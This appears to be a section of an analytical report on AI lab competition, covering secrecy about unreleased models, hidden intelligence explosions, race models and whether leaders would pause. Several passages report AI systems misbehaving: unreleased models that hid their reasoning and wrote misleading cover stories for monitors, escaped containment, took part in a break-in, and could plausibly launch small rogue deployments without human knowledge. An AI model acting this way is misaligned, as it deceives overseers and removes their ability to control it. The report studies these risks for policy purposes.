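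Another reply is that some know-how is hard to transfer. A rival that rents a model may get a good engineer, but it doesn't get the maker's experimental records, internal tools or knowledge of what has already failed. Even with a complete copy of the leader's code, a rival might need months to understand it, and a fast-moving leader would have replaced it by then. Yudkowsky argued similarly in 2008 that one AI's insights might not suit a rival's design. However, today's leading models have a lot in common, and the AI that writes the unfamiliar code can also help a rival understand it. A lack of know-how therefore probably slows followers down more than it stops them.

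The strongest reply is that the leader needn't sell its best model. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Claude Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it had not made available to the general public. In Whitfill's example above, if the leader waited six months to sell each model, the follower could rent nothing better than what it already had, and its lag would stay at six months.

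## Secrecy about methods and unreleased models

If a lab keeps its best model to itself, rivals can't pay to use it or train their own models on its outputs. They also have to guess how far ahead the lab is, so secrecy affects how hard they work as well as what they can copy.

### Three kinds of secrecy

Labs can hide how they achieved something, hide that they achieved it, or announce a model but keep it for their own use.

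Hiding a technique slows imitation but does little to discourage it. OpenAI hid how its first reasoning model worked, but rivals could see that a method existed and what it could do. DeepSeek had its own reasoning model within about four months.

Hiding a capability altogether can protect a lead better than hiding only the methods behind it. Unless word leaks out, rivals don't know there is anything to imitate. They may also underestimate the leader and work less hard. But this works only while rivals assume that a lab's public releases show what it can do. Once they know that labs hold back their best work, a quiet period no longer reassures them, and they may race to close a lead that doesn't exist.

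When a lab announces a model but keeps it internal, rivals learn that the capability is within reach, which gives them a reason to work harder, but they can't train on the model's answers. Anthropic did something close to this with Claude Mythos Preview. Its research teams were using the model by March 2026, and in April it gave access to a limited group of organisations, mainly to find and fix security flaws in important software.

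Labs can also publish what a secret model produces. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, that one of Anthropic's mathematicians produced with an unreleased version of Claude. Rivals can see from the proof how capable the model is, but it gives them very little to train on.

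### How a delay can hide a speed-up

Deployment lag is the time between when a lab gains a capability internally and when outsiders can see or use it. A longer lag can make a lab look slow while it is speeding up.

In the earlier example, a leader triples its speed from 1 to 3 points a month at month 0, with a follower six months behind. Suppose the leader used to release its models after two months but now waits six.

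| Month | Leader's internal model | Leader's public model | Follower's best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 98 | 94 |
| 4 | 112 | 98 | 98 |
| 6 | 118 | 100 | 100 |

The leader's public model improves by only 2 points in six months, so the leader seems to have slowed to a third of its old speed. The follower thinks it has caught up, but it is 18 points behind. If the leader had kept releasing after two months, its public model would have reached 112 by month 6 and everyone would have noticed the change.

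Acceleration also makes progress look more sudden from outside, even if the lab doesn't change its release schedule. If a lab releases a model every six months, each model would improve on the last by 6 points at the old speed and by 18 at the new one. The lab's staff would see steady improvement, while rivals and governments would see a few large jumps with little warning.

### Why a lab might stop releasing its best model

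Keeping a model internal stops rivals from distilling it or using it for their own research. It may also free chips that the lab's own agents could put to good use. The lab would still need chips to serve its older models, but it would avoid a rush of demand for the newest one.

Safety seems to be the most pressing reason in late 2026 for keeping models unreleased. More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the unreleased models could be released safely. In internal tests the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control. Some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use,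 and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

The accounts are anonymous, and worried employees may be more likely than others to talk to a reporter. "Far more powerful" also does not specify how large the gap is. Still, two dozen sources across two companies are hard to dismiss, and the mathematical results show that at least some internal models are remarkably capable.

Safety is a better argument for withholding such a model from customers than for using it internally. Withholding it prevents customers from misusing it but doesn't stop the model from misbehaving inside the lab. Unreleased models were responsible for some of the industry's most serious incidents, including a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company had delayed pretraining a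 recent model to allow for more security. Internal use may even be the riskiest use in a self-improvement loop, because the model would be helping to build its successor.

Withholding a model most obviously costs a lab revenue. A leader that is six months ahead can hold each model back for six months and still sell something as good as the follower's best, although it could no longer charge extra for being ahead. If it waits any longer, its product will be worse than its rival's. Leads in released models have recently lasted a few months at most, so a lab that held back alone would soon start to lose customers, though it would lose fewer if its rivals held back too.

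Mills describes a compromise in which companies keep frontier models internal and give outsiders access only through products for particular fields, such as science, maths or office work. This would bring in some revenue, and a narrow product should be less useful to a rival than open access to the whole model.

A lab that withholds its best model also loses feedback. Customers try things that internal testers wouldn't think of, and their complaints show where a model fails. This matters less to a lab that mainly wants its AI to do AI research, since its own staff are expert at using AI for that work.

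The effect of secrecy on recruitment is harder to predict. A visible lead attracts researchers, but the chance to work with a model that nobody outside the lab can use might also attract them. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reports that Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, left to lead work on recursive self-improvement at OpenAI.

Governments are likely to trust a lab less if they first hear about a dangerous capability through an accident. A lab can reduce this risk by telling officials what it doesn't tell the public. After releasing GPT-5.6 in July 2026, OpenAI spent a week briefing officials in Washington on Astra, a more powerful model.

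### Could a lab hide an intelligence explosion?

In the extreme case, a lab would close the self-improvement loop, tell nobody, and emerge with AI far beyond anything its rivals or any government expected. The lab could improve its software using chips it already has, so it wouldn't need to build anything outsiders could see. It could keep selling older models, and everyone else would judge it by those. As AI took over the research, fewer people would need to know. The lab also wouldn't have to keep the secret for long. In the earlier example with r = 1, six months at eight times the normal speed made software 256 times as efficient.

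One objection is that investors have to pay for all this and will want to know what they are buying. Before Anthropic could sell shares to the public, it had to publish a prospectus disclosing how much it spends on compute and how much of that goes to research. But these totals don't show how much of the research AI directs, or how quickly the research is progressing.

Compute use is also only partly visible to outsiders. Anthropic's cloud suppliers may learn a good deal about how much compute it needs, but most of that compute already goes to purposes other than serving customers. If AI replaced people in choosing experiments, the total might not change.

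Staff are probably the biggest obstacle to secrecy. Many people at a lab would notice if its models suddenly became much better at research, and some would talk to friends, reporters or officials. Mills's article is evidence of this. Such leaks give outsiders a general impression, but not enough detail to judge how large the lead is. Whistleblowers could provide more detail if they knew what was happening and could reach someone able to assess it. Both conditions would be harder to meet if a lab needed only a few people to supervise its agents.

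A lab with a large research staff therefore probably couldn't hide for long that its AI systems were improving themselves. It could much more easily hide how fast they were improving. Rivals and governments would then know that self-improvement was under way, but not whether they had two years to respond or two months.

### What outsiders have been able to see

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the broadest look so far at the labs' internal models. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies were using them. The assessment covered February and March 2026.

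METR tested AI agents on benchmarks and open-ended challenges, such as trying to hack METR's own infrastructure. Where progress was easy to verify, the agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary.

METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

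The exercise is a useful precedent because the labs let outsiders examine secret models without releasing them. It also assessed companies at a particular time, whereas most risk assessments examine a single model when it is released and so never cover models that stay internal.

METR's later work at Anthropic shows how secrecy can limit this kind of inspection. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, although it made no redactions. For the November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR could at least say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the conclusions depended on the redacted material. Anthropic then redacted most of the key evidence, on the grounds that the details could help its competitors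 speed up. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

A detailed account of why research has sped up would help the public check METR's conclusion, but it could also help rivals speed up their own research.

That explanation works less well for another difference between what Anthropic told METR and what it told the public. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in redacted form in August, covers both released and unreleased models and refers to one only as "Model 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in the public version that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

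In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A rival couldn't copy anything from that number, but might have taken it as a reason to hurry.

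The public sees little of this work unless a lab or an evaluator chooses to publish. In the *TIME* article *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, Perrigo (2026) presented a report published in October 2026 as a rare look inside the labs' efforts to build self-improving AI.

### What secrecy does to the whole field

Secrecy can increase a lab's lead while slowing everyone down, including the leader, because each lab has less of the others' work to build on. Burtsev (2026) expresses this idea mathematically in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*.

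The model starts with one lab and a number that resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic:

R_AI = χa/σ.

Here a is how strongly better AI raises research productivity, χ (chi) is the share of that gain that survives testing, integration and training to reach the next model, and σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder. If R_AI is above 1, a small improvement leads to a larger one in the next round, while below 1 the effect fades. In the earlier equation for a single lab, χa is 1 and σ is 1/r, so R_AI equals r, the returns to research.

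More money or compute makes each round faster but, in the simplest version of the model, doesn't change R_AI, so progress can be rapid without being self-amplifying. A lab's R_AI can also pass 1 with little visible change at first, so even its own staff might mistake the start of an intelligence explosion for ordinary acceleration.

An improvement at one lab can also raise the productivity of the others. Burtsev puts these effects in a matrix K. The entry K_ij is the gain that lab i gets from an improvement at lab j, divided by how quickly progress gets harder for lab i. The diagonal entries describe each lab's own self-improvement loop. The reproduction number of the whole field is the largest eigenvalue of K, which is roughly the factor by which an improvement grows each round, counting its effects at every lab.

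Suppose an improvement of size 1 at either of two labs leads to a further improvement of 0.7 at that lab and 0.4 at the other, or 1.1 in total. After another round the total is 1.21. The field is self-amplifying even though neither lab would be on its own. If secrecy halves the exchange between labs from 0.4 to 0.2, the total shrinks by a tenth every round.

Burtsev simulates three ways of organising the field. In the closed scenario, the leading lab has a reproduction number of exactly 1 and the labs exchange little. In the open scenario, every lab's reproduction number is below 1 but the labs exchange a lot. In the third, large blocs compete globally. The table shows how long the first lab or bloc takes to reach broadly competent AI (AGI), and how much longer it takes for one of them to reach superintelligence.

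| Scenario | Research effort | Feedback delay | Years to AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed labs | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open ecosystem | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1.0 years | 9.0 | 4.5 |

The global competition scenario has the most research effort because rivalry attracts extra resources. But the blocs share less than the labs in the open scenario, share unevenly, and take longer to copy and absorb each other's advances. They reach AGI first because of the extra effort, then take longer than the open ecosystem to get from there to superintelligence.

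The years in the table depend on effort levels, delays and strengths of exchange that Burtsev chose for illustration, so they are not forecasts. Burtsev also placed AGI and superintelligence at 0.5 and 0.8 on an arbitrary scale from 0 to 1. Expert surveys informed only the baseline speed, which would produce AGI in 2050 without self-improvement. The scenarios also differ in several ways, so they can't show how much of the difference in their results comes from secrecy. If the leading closed lab had started with a stronger internal loop, secrecy might have looked like much less of a disadvantage.

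The two-lab example is more useful because it shows that secrecy slows the leader only if rivals' discoveries would have helped it. If followers mostly copy, the leader loses little by keeping its methods secret. Raman and colleagues found little sign that leading labs learn from one another, which is weak evidence that secrecy would slow the leader only slightly. Anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast may also see slower progress across the field as a benefit.

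### Laws that restrict or require sharing

Governments can impose secrecy too. In October 2026 China published a draft list of technologies whose export it would ban or restrict. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports 14 additions to the prohibited list and 26 to the restricted one, and 23 of the 40 concern AI. The draft would ban exports of the core technology behind large models trained on key sensitive national data, and behind agents that serve national defence, core government affairs or key information infrastructure.

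Beijing's export rules are much narrower than a general ban on sharing AI. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they cover the overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology, but exempt access through programming interfaces and technology already public through papers or open-source releases. A foreign rival could still query a Chinese model through such an interface and train on the answers, but it couldn't buy the restricted technology behind the model.

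China's commerce ministry presents the revision as routine and not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that part of the system is already in force, with some transfers requiring advance registration since October 16.

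For now the controls probably matter little to the race at the frontier, because American labs are ahead and Chinese labs publish many of their best models. They would matter more if a Chinese lab made a breakthrough in self-improvement, because the Chinese government could legally keep the method in the country.

A country can restrict its AI technology and still warn others of danger. For example, it can report that an AI has escaped its controls without explaining how to build it. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) notes that China's draft export restrictions came as China and the United States were making progress on a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

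California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Because the summaries go to officials, a lab can describe a secret model's risks without giving its competitors the details. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

The labs themselves say more openness is needed. In December 2025, OpenAI described recursive self-improvement as potentially dangerous if researchers don't share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). More recently, OpenAI said the public needs to understand how the most capable systems are driving research inside the labs, as quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

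METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers work with METR to publish evidence on what their internal incidents reveal about their models' aims, whether internal agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how far automation is speeding up progress. A lab could provide much of this evidence without revealing its methods. But if it published a credible figure for its speed, rivals would also learn how far behind they were, which might lead them to race harder.

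## How rival companies respond to falling behind

A lab that falls behind can try to catch up, try to make the leader's advantage worth less, or stop competing. (States can also use sabotage.) Its choice affects how dangerous the race becomes, because some ways of catching up involve taking more risk.

### What companies have done so far

| Response | When it is most attractive | Example from 2025 or 2026 |
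|---|---|---|
| Spend more | The lab has money and mainly lacks chips | xAI's $20 billion fundraising |
| Poach staff | People still direct the research | Meta's pay offers of more than $100 million |
| Imitate | The leader sells access to its best models | Moonshot's alleged distillation of Claude |
| Give models away | The lab couldn't charge much for them anyway | Moonshot's release of Kimi K3's weights |
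| Specialise | The leader can't be best at everything | Ricursive Intelligence's work on chip design |
| Merge or pool compute | Each partner has something the other lacks | SpaceX's takeover of xAI |
| Sue or lobby | Slowing the leader costs less than catching it | xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI |
| Cut safety work | The race is close and testing takes time | OpenAI's shorter safety tests |
| Give up | Catching up costs more than it is worth | Apple's decision to build on Google's Gemini |

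Some of these examples fit only loosely. Ricursive Intelligence specialised from the start, so it was never a general lab that fell behind. SpaceX isn't an AI lab, and the leading labs all remain separate companies. Apple announced in January 2026 that it would base its next models on Gemini, but it had never been at the frontier. None of the main frontier labs has publicly dropped out, although SpaceX came closest when it agreed to rent a large number of chips to Anthropic.

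A follower gives up little revenue by publishing its model's weights if customers would pay much more for the leader's model. Publishing them also puts pressure on the leader's prices, whether or not the follower intends it. As the follower's model improves, it gives up more revenue by releasing the weights. That may be why Moonshot had not yet published the weights of Kimi K3's stronger successor by October 2026, though it may have just needed more time.

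xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, accusing it of hiring xAI's employees to obtain trade secrets, which OpenAI denied. Lobbying is harder to interpret. A follower might support a general slowdown in order to hold back the leader, but in September 2026 the leaders wanted one too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, note that xAI's Elon Musk backed the idea after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed it. They also cite critics who think that government intervention would mainly protect the companies already in front.

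The evidence on safety is mixed. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to check new models, compared with months for GPT-4, and that people familiar with the matter blamed competition. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Its safety framework from that month allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. But OpenAI wasn't clearly behind at the time, so this is evidence about competition in general. Labs also sometimes pause for safety during a close race. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the Hugging Face break-in led OpenAI to pause its model training.

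### When a follower quits and when it gambles

Economists have studied a similar choice in patent races, where several firms pay for research but only the first to finish gets the patent. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole, 1983) showed that even a tiny head start can settle such a race. If the firms can see each other's progress and the leader can match anything the follower does, the follower knows it will never get in front, so it quits to save money. Economists call this preemption. The leader can then slow down because it has no rival left in the race.

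A company that has fallen behind has a reason to stay in the race if it can leapfrog the leader. It might make progress before the leader notices, or make a lucky discovery that lets it skip a stage of research.

*Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) models a race in which progress at every stage depends partly on luck, so the follower always has some chance of winning. The follower tries less hard than the leader, and both try hardest when they are level.

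A simple example shows when a follower should continue, gamble or quit. Suppose two labs are competing for a prize worth $100 billion. Each round costs each lab $10 billion, and a coin toss decides which of them makes the next breakthrough. The leader needs one more breakthrough to win. The follower can do ordinary research, or it can spend its $10 billion on a long shot that has a 15% chance of winning outright and otherwise loses the race.

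| Breakthroughs the follower needs | Chance of winning by ordinary research | Value of ordinary research | Value of the long shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $40 billion | $5 billion |
| 2 | 25% | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| 3 | 12.5% | −$5 billion | $5 billion |

The follower should do ordinary research if it needs one or two breakthroughs. If it needs three, it should gamble on a long shot, or quit if none is available. Gambling makes sense because the follower is no worse off losing badly than losing narrowly. If the long shot involves skipping safety checks, the public also bears some of the risk, so the follower bears even less of the potential harm.

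The AI race isn't currently winner-take-all. OpenAI and Anthropic both have very large revenues, so whichever is behind has a good reason to stay in the race and something to lose from a reckless gamble. A follower's incentives would change if it expected that whichever lab closed the self-improvement loop first would take nearly everything.

Automated research turns more of the cost of research into compute, which labs often commit to years in advance. If the follower in the example had to pay its $10 billion a round whether or not it quit, it would never quit. Even with three breakthroughs to go, ordinary research would be worth $12.5 billion and the long shot $15 billion, so it would still choose the long shot. A lab that could rent its chips to someone else, as SpaceX has done, would find it easier to quit.

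Secrecy also keeps followers from being discouraged, because they don't know how far behind they are. Automation may also make leapfrogging easier, because a better algorithm could let a lab improve quickly on the chips it already has. If progress instead comes mostly from steady engineering, as Anthropic argues, followers have fewer shortcuts to find, and a large lead should discourage them more.

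A follower could also gamble in a new way, by letting its agents work without waiting for people to check the results. Labs already complain that human review is a bottleneck, so skipping it could speed up their work a lot, but at the time when the agents' mistakes matter most. On balance, automation seems more likely to make a rich follower gamble than quit, though a start-up with little compute is more likely to be discouraged.

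In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI, and each earns more when its own AI improves and less when its rival's does. Development costs nothing, so a firm saves no money by quitting. In the equilibrium where the firms restrain themselves, a firm that is behind goes at full speed until it catches up, while the leader may pause. The follower's rush does no direct harm in this model, because the danger depends only on how far the most capable AI has outpaced safety. In reality, a careless follower might cause a disaster with an AI weaker than the leader's.

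### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of how competition affects safety. In the model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

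A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A larger μ means that skill matters more relative to cutting corners.

Suppose first that the n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it now has an extra risk ε of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so

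s = μ/(en),

up to a maximum of 1. Safety falls as the number of teams rises. A team with many rivals is unlikely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own victory more dangerous.

The table applies the paper's formulas to μ = 2 and e = 1.

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster with 2 teams | Risk of disaster with 5 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
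| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowing more about capabilities raises the risk because teams can tell when cutting corners would benefit them. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it has to set its safety low enough that the second team can't gain by being even less safe. The leader's safety level is then its capability lead over the second team divided by e. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.25 ahead chooses a safety level of 25%, and one that is at least 1 ahead can be completely safe.

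Adding teams can lower the risk if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because a weak, reckless team is then less likely to win. At μ = 10 and e = 1, the risk is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

When capabilities are public, the model gives some reason to welcome a large lead. A lab that pulls far ahead through self-improvement could be careful without being overtaken, and the danger would return as its rivals caught up. But this holds only if the leader wants to be careful and knows how, and if the size of its lead is visible.

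The model also leaves out much of what happens in a real race. Each team chooses its safety level once, so it can't respond to a rival's choice, learn from an accident, build a reputation or quit. Capability is assigned at random and doesn't depend on spending or earlier discoveries. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller model could include uncertain information, different levels of enmity and a race that unfolds over time.

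The result about knowledge probably depends most on this one-shot design. When firms can respond to each other over time, each can slow down on condition that the other does too, but only if it can see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh find that hiding internal capabilities makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival can react. So publishing a lab's true speed might make rivals race harder if they have no way to agree on restraint, and help them hold back if they do.

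### An experiment on falling behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a race that lasts several rounds. Each person played a company racing against one other company. The study analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online, whose average age was 28.5. About 44% were from South Africa.

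In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe, they earned 1 unit each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. After five rounds, the game had a 20% chance of ending each round. When it ended, the player in front won 100 units, worth £2, or the two split the prize if they were level.

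A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the game. The maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game, and only players who had chosen Unsafe in every round faced the full risk. Players chose Unsafe about 58% of the time.

Both hypotheses registered in advance failed. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and a separate test of their attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The result in the paper's title comes from a later, exploratory analysis.

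In that analysis, a player's behaviour depended most clearly on what the opponent had just done. For a player who had just chosen Safe and would otherwise have had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe, an Unsafe move by the opponent raised that chance to about 65%. Being one step behind raised a 50% chance to about 57%, but only after both players had chosen Safe. This effect was barely significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). In simpler versions that averaged over all situations, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, but that effect wasn't significant at the 5% level.

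Whether a player was ahead or behind is also hard to separate from personality, because players could get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than their opponents. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that their estimates don't show causation. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that people respond to a rival's risk-taking, but only weak evidence that falling behind makes them reckless.

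The prize may explain why the level of risk mattered so little. Suppose one player always chooses Safe and the other chooses Unsafe once in nine rounds. The second player wins the whole prize and, even in the riskiest version, has only a 10% chance of a setback, so the expected prize is 90 units, compared with 50 for a tie. Losers couldn't suffer a setback, so a player who was behind had little to lose from choosing Unsafe, like the follower with the long shot.

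These percentages come from players who risked a few pounds, couldn't quit or spend more, and harmed nobody else when things went wrong, so they aren't forecasts for AI companies. A company's directors, investors, employees and regulators might each restrain it or push it to go faster. The finding about copying a rival's risks seems the most likely to apply to companies, since it also appears in many other experiments with repeated games. A company that sees a rival release models with less testing may well feel pressure to do the same.

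### How much of the danger comes from the contest

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much competition adds to the risk. The two milestones, automated engineering and superhuman science, are the same as in Gan's model of a race between countries. In this model, three identical labs each choose what share of their compute to devote to capability research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three, and a lab that finishes earlier has better odds of winning a commercial prize.

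Delay makes development safer in this model because safety research continues in the meantime. A lab will accept another month of delay only if it reduces the danger by some minimum amount, which Gan calls the lab's hurdle. If one rule bound all the labs, they would accept a month that reduced the cumulative hazard (the total danger over time) by just 0.25 percentage points, which is r, the monthly cost of waiting for their profits.

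A racing lab's hurdle is much higher:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

With three labs (N = 3), a prize worth half of the industry's total value (π = 0.5), and κ = 0.075, where κ measures how much an early finish improves a lab's odds, the hurdle is about 8.3 points. The racing wedge is the gap between this and 0.25 points. About 0.5 points of the wedge arise because each lab counts only its own third of the danger its speed creates, and 7.5 come from the contest for the prize.

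| Situation | Share of compute spent on capability research | Time between the milestones | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule binds all three labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest therefore closes 63 points, or 91%, of the 69-point gap between racing and a common rule. But this share depends on which of the two causes Gan removes first, because they reinforce each other. If each lab already counted all the danger from its own research, removing the contest would close only 39% of the gap. The average across the two orders is 65%.

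The 91% figure also results partly from how Gan set up the model. The 75% probability of catastrophe is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose κ so that racing labs would spend half their compute on research. If labs race that hard despite that much danger, and the model allows only three motives, the contest has to be very strong. Labs might also race because they think the danger is much lower. With a 25% probability of catastrophe, removing the contest first closes 69% of the gap, and the average over both orders falls to 44%. When the probability is below about 12%, no value of κ makes labs spend half their compute on research. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5% to 10%.

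The model makes other strong assumptions. Each lab picks one research share and keeps it throughout, spends a fixed 5% of its compute on safety, and gets no benefit from revenue along the way. The model also assumes that the danger ends when AI reaches the second milestone. The paper's results are therefore better evidence that competition could multiply the risk than of how large the increase would be.

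The three labs are identical, so none starts behind, but the same formulas also apply to a lab that does. A lab that would finish a year after two evenly matched rivals has a 17% chance of winning the prize. Finishing one month earlier would improve its odds enough to raise the expected value of its stake by about 2.1%, compared with 2.5% when all three labs are level. Being behind slightly weakens the lab's incentive to speed up, as Harris and Vickers would predict, but the incentive is still strong.

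Gan's model also applies to two of the responses in the first table, merging and releasing weights. With two labs instead of three, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53%, which suggests that mergers could make the race safer. If every lab immediately published everything it learned about improving AI, the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule, since nobody could get ahead. A follower giving away its weights wouldn't have this effect, because the leader would keep its methods private.

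### The promise to stop competing

A follower could also help the leader. OpenAI worried that the last stage of the race would leave too little time for safety, so it promised in its 2018 Charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. The Charter defines this as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The details would depend on each case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

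In the terms of *Racing to the Precipice*, the promise would merge two teams and reduce the enmity between them. It would also take effect late in the race, when a gamble is most tempting.

It is unclear whether the promise still stands. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, state officials made the Charter part of their conditions. The agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) requires the new company to publish the Charter, and Delaware News (2025) reports that the company must use the Charter's principles in carrying out its mission. Not For Private Gain, an advocacy group, concluded in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that OpenAI had renewed the promise. But the group said the promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which it is not.

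Six months later, OpenAI's chief executive published new principles that leave out the promise. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects only that OpenAI will sometimes need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) interpreted the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. In June, OpenAI (2026) described the five new principles as the guide to its work, but the old Charter was still on its website. The company doesn't seem to have withdrawn the promise, though it doesn't seem to be basing its plans on it either.

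Even if OpenAI meant to keep its promise to help a safety-conscious rival that was close to success, the wording would make that promise easy to avoid. The Charter doesn't specify who decides whether a rival meets those conditions, and OpenAI could argue that it is just as close as the rival. The promise would be easiest to keep if OpenAI were far behind, because it would have less to give up, though it would also have less help to offer.

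The labs have found it easier to cooperate while still racing. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that by mid-September the three companies had been working together on safety for several weeks.

Competition law makes it risky for a lab to stop competing in order to help the leader. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a case in which four consumers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Their complaint relies on the companies' public statements. A lab that helped the leader in this way would probably attract similar lawsuits unless the government had approved the arrangement first.

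## Whether the leader would slow down

A lab that is ahead can use part of its lead to test its models for longer, fix its security or study why its AI misbehaves, and still finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* gives this some support, because the leader in its model can be completely safe if its lead is large enough. A real leader has more to worry about, because its rivals keep making progress while it waits.

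### Spending a lead

Suppose a lab compares its newest internal model with its closest rival's best public one and concludes it is six months ahead. It decides to spend four of those months on safety. If the rival has an unreleased model five months ahead of its public one, the true lead is only one month, and the lab will be in second place for most of its pause.

To pause without losing first place, the lab needs a lead longer than the pause, and it needs to know how long its lead really is. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each held first place in released models only briefly, so any of the three would probably lose it by stopping alone for half a year.

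Losing first place matters most for safety if the new leader is less careful. If the closest rival would pause too, the leader can rely on its lead over the next rival. Suppose Lab A is one month ahead of Lab B and eight months ahead of Lab C, which won't slow down. If only A pauses, it can stop for about a month before B catches up. If B pauses too, both can stop for at least seven months before C catches up. The leading American labs seem to be in roughly this position, close to one another and well ahead of the Chinese labs, so an agreement among a few of them could give them much more time to pause than any of them has alone.

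Slowing down also helps only if researchers can use the time well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling later ones. He compares studying them for this purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn far more from them. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if labs used it for safety research.

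### What the labs said and did in 2026

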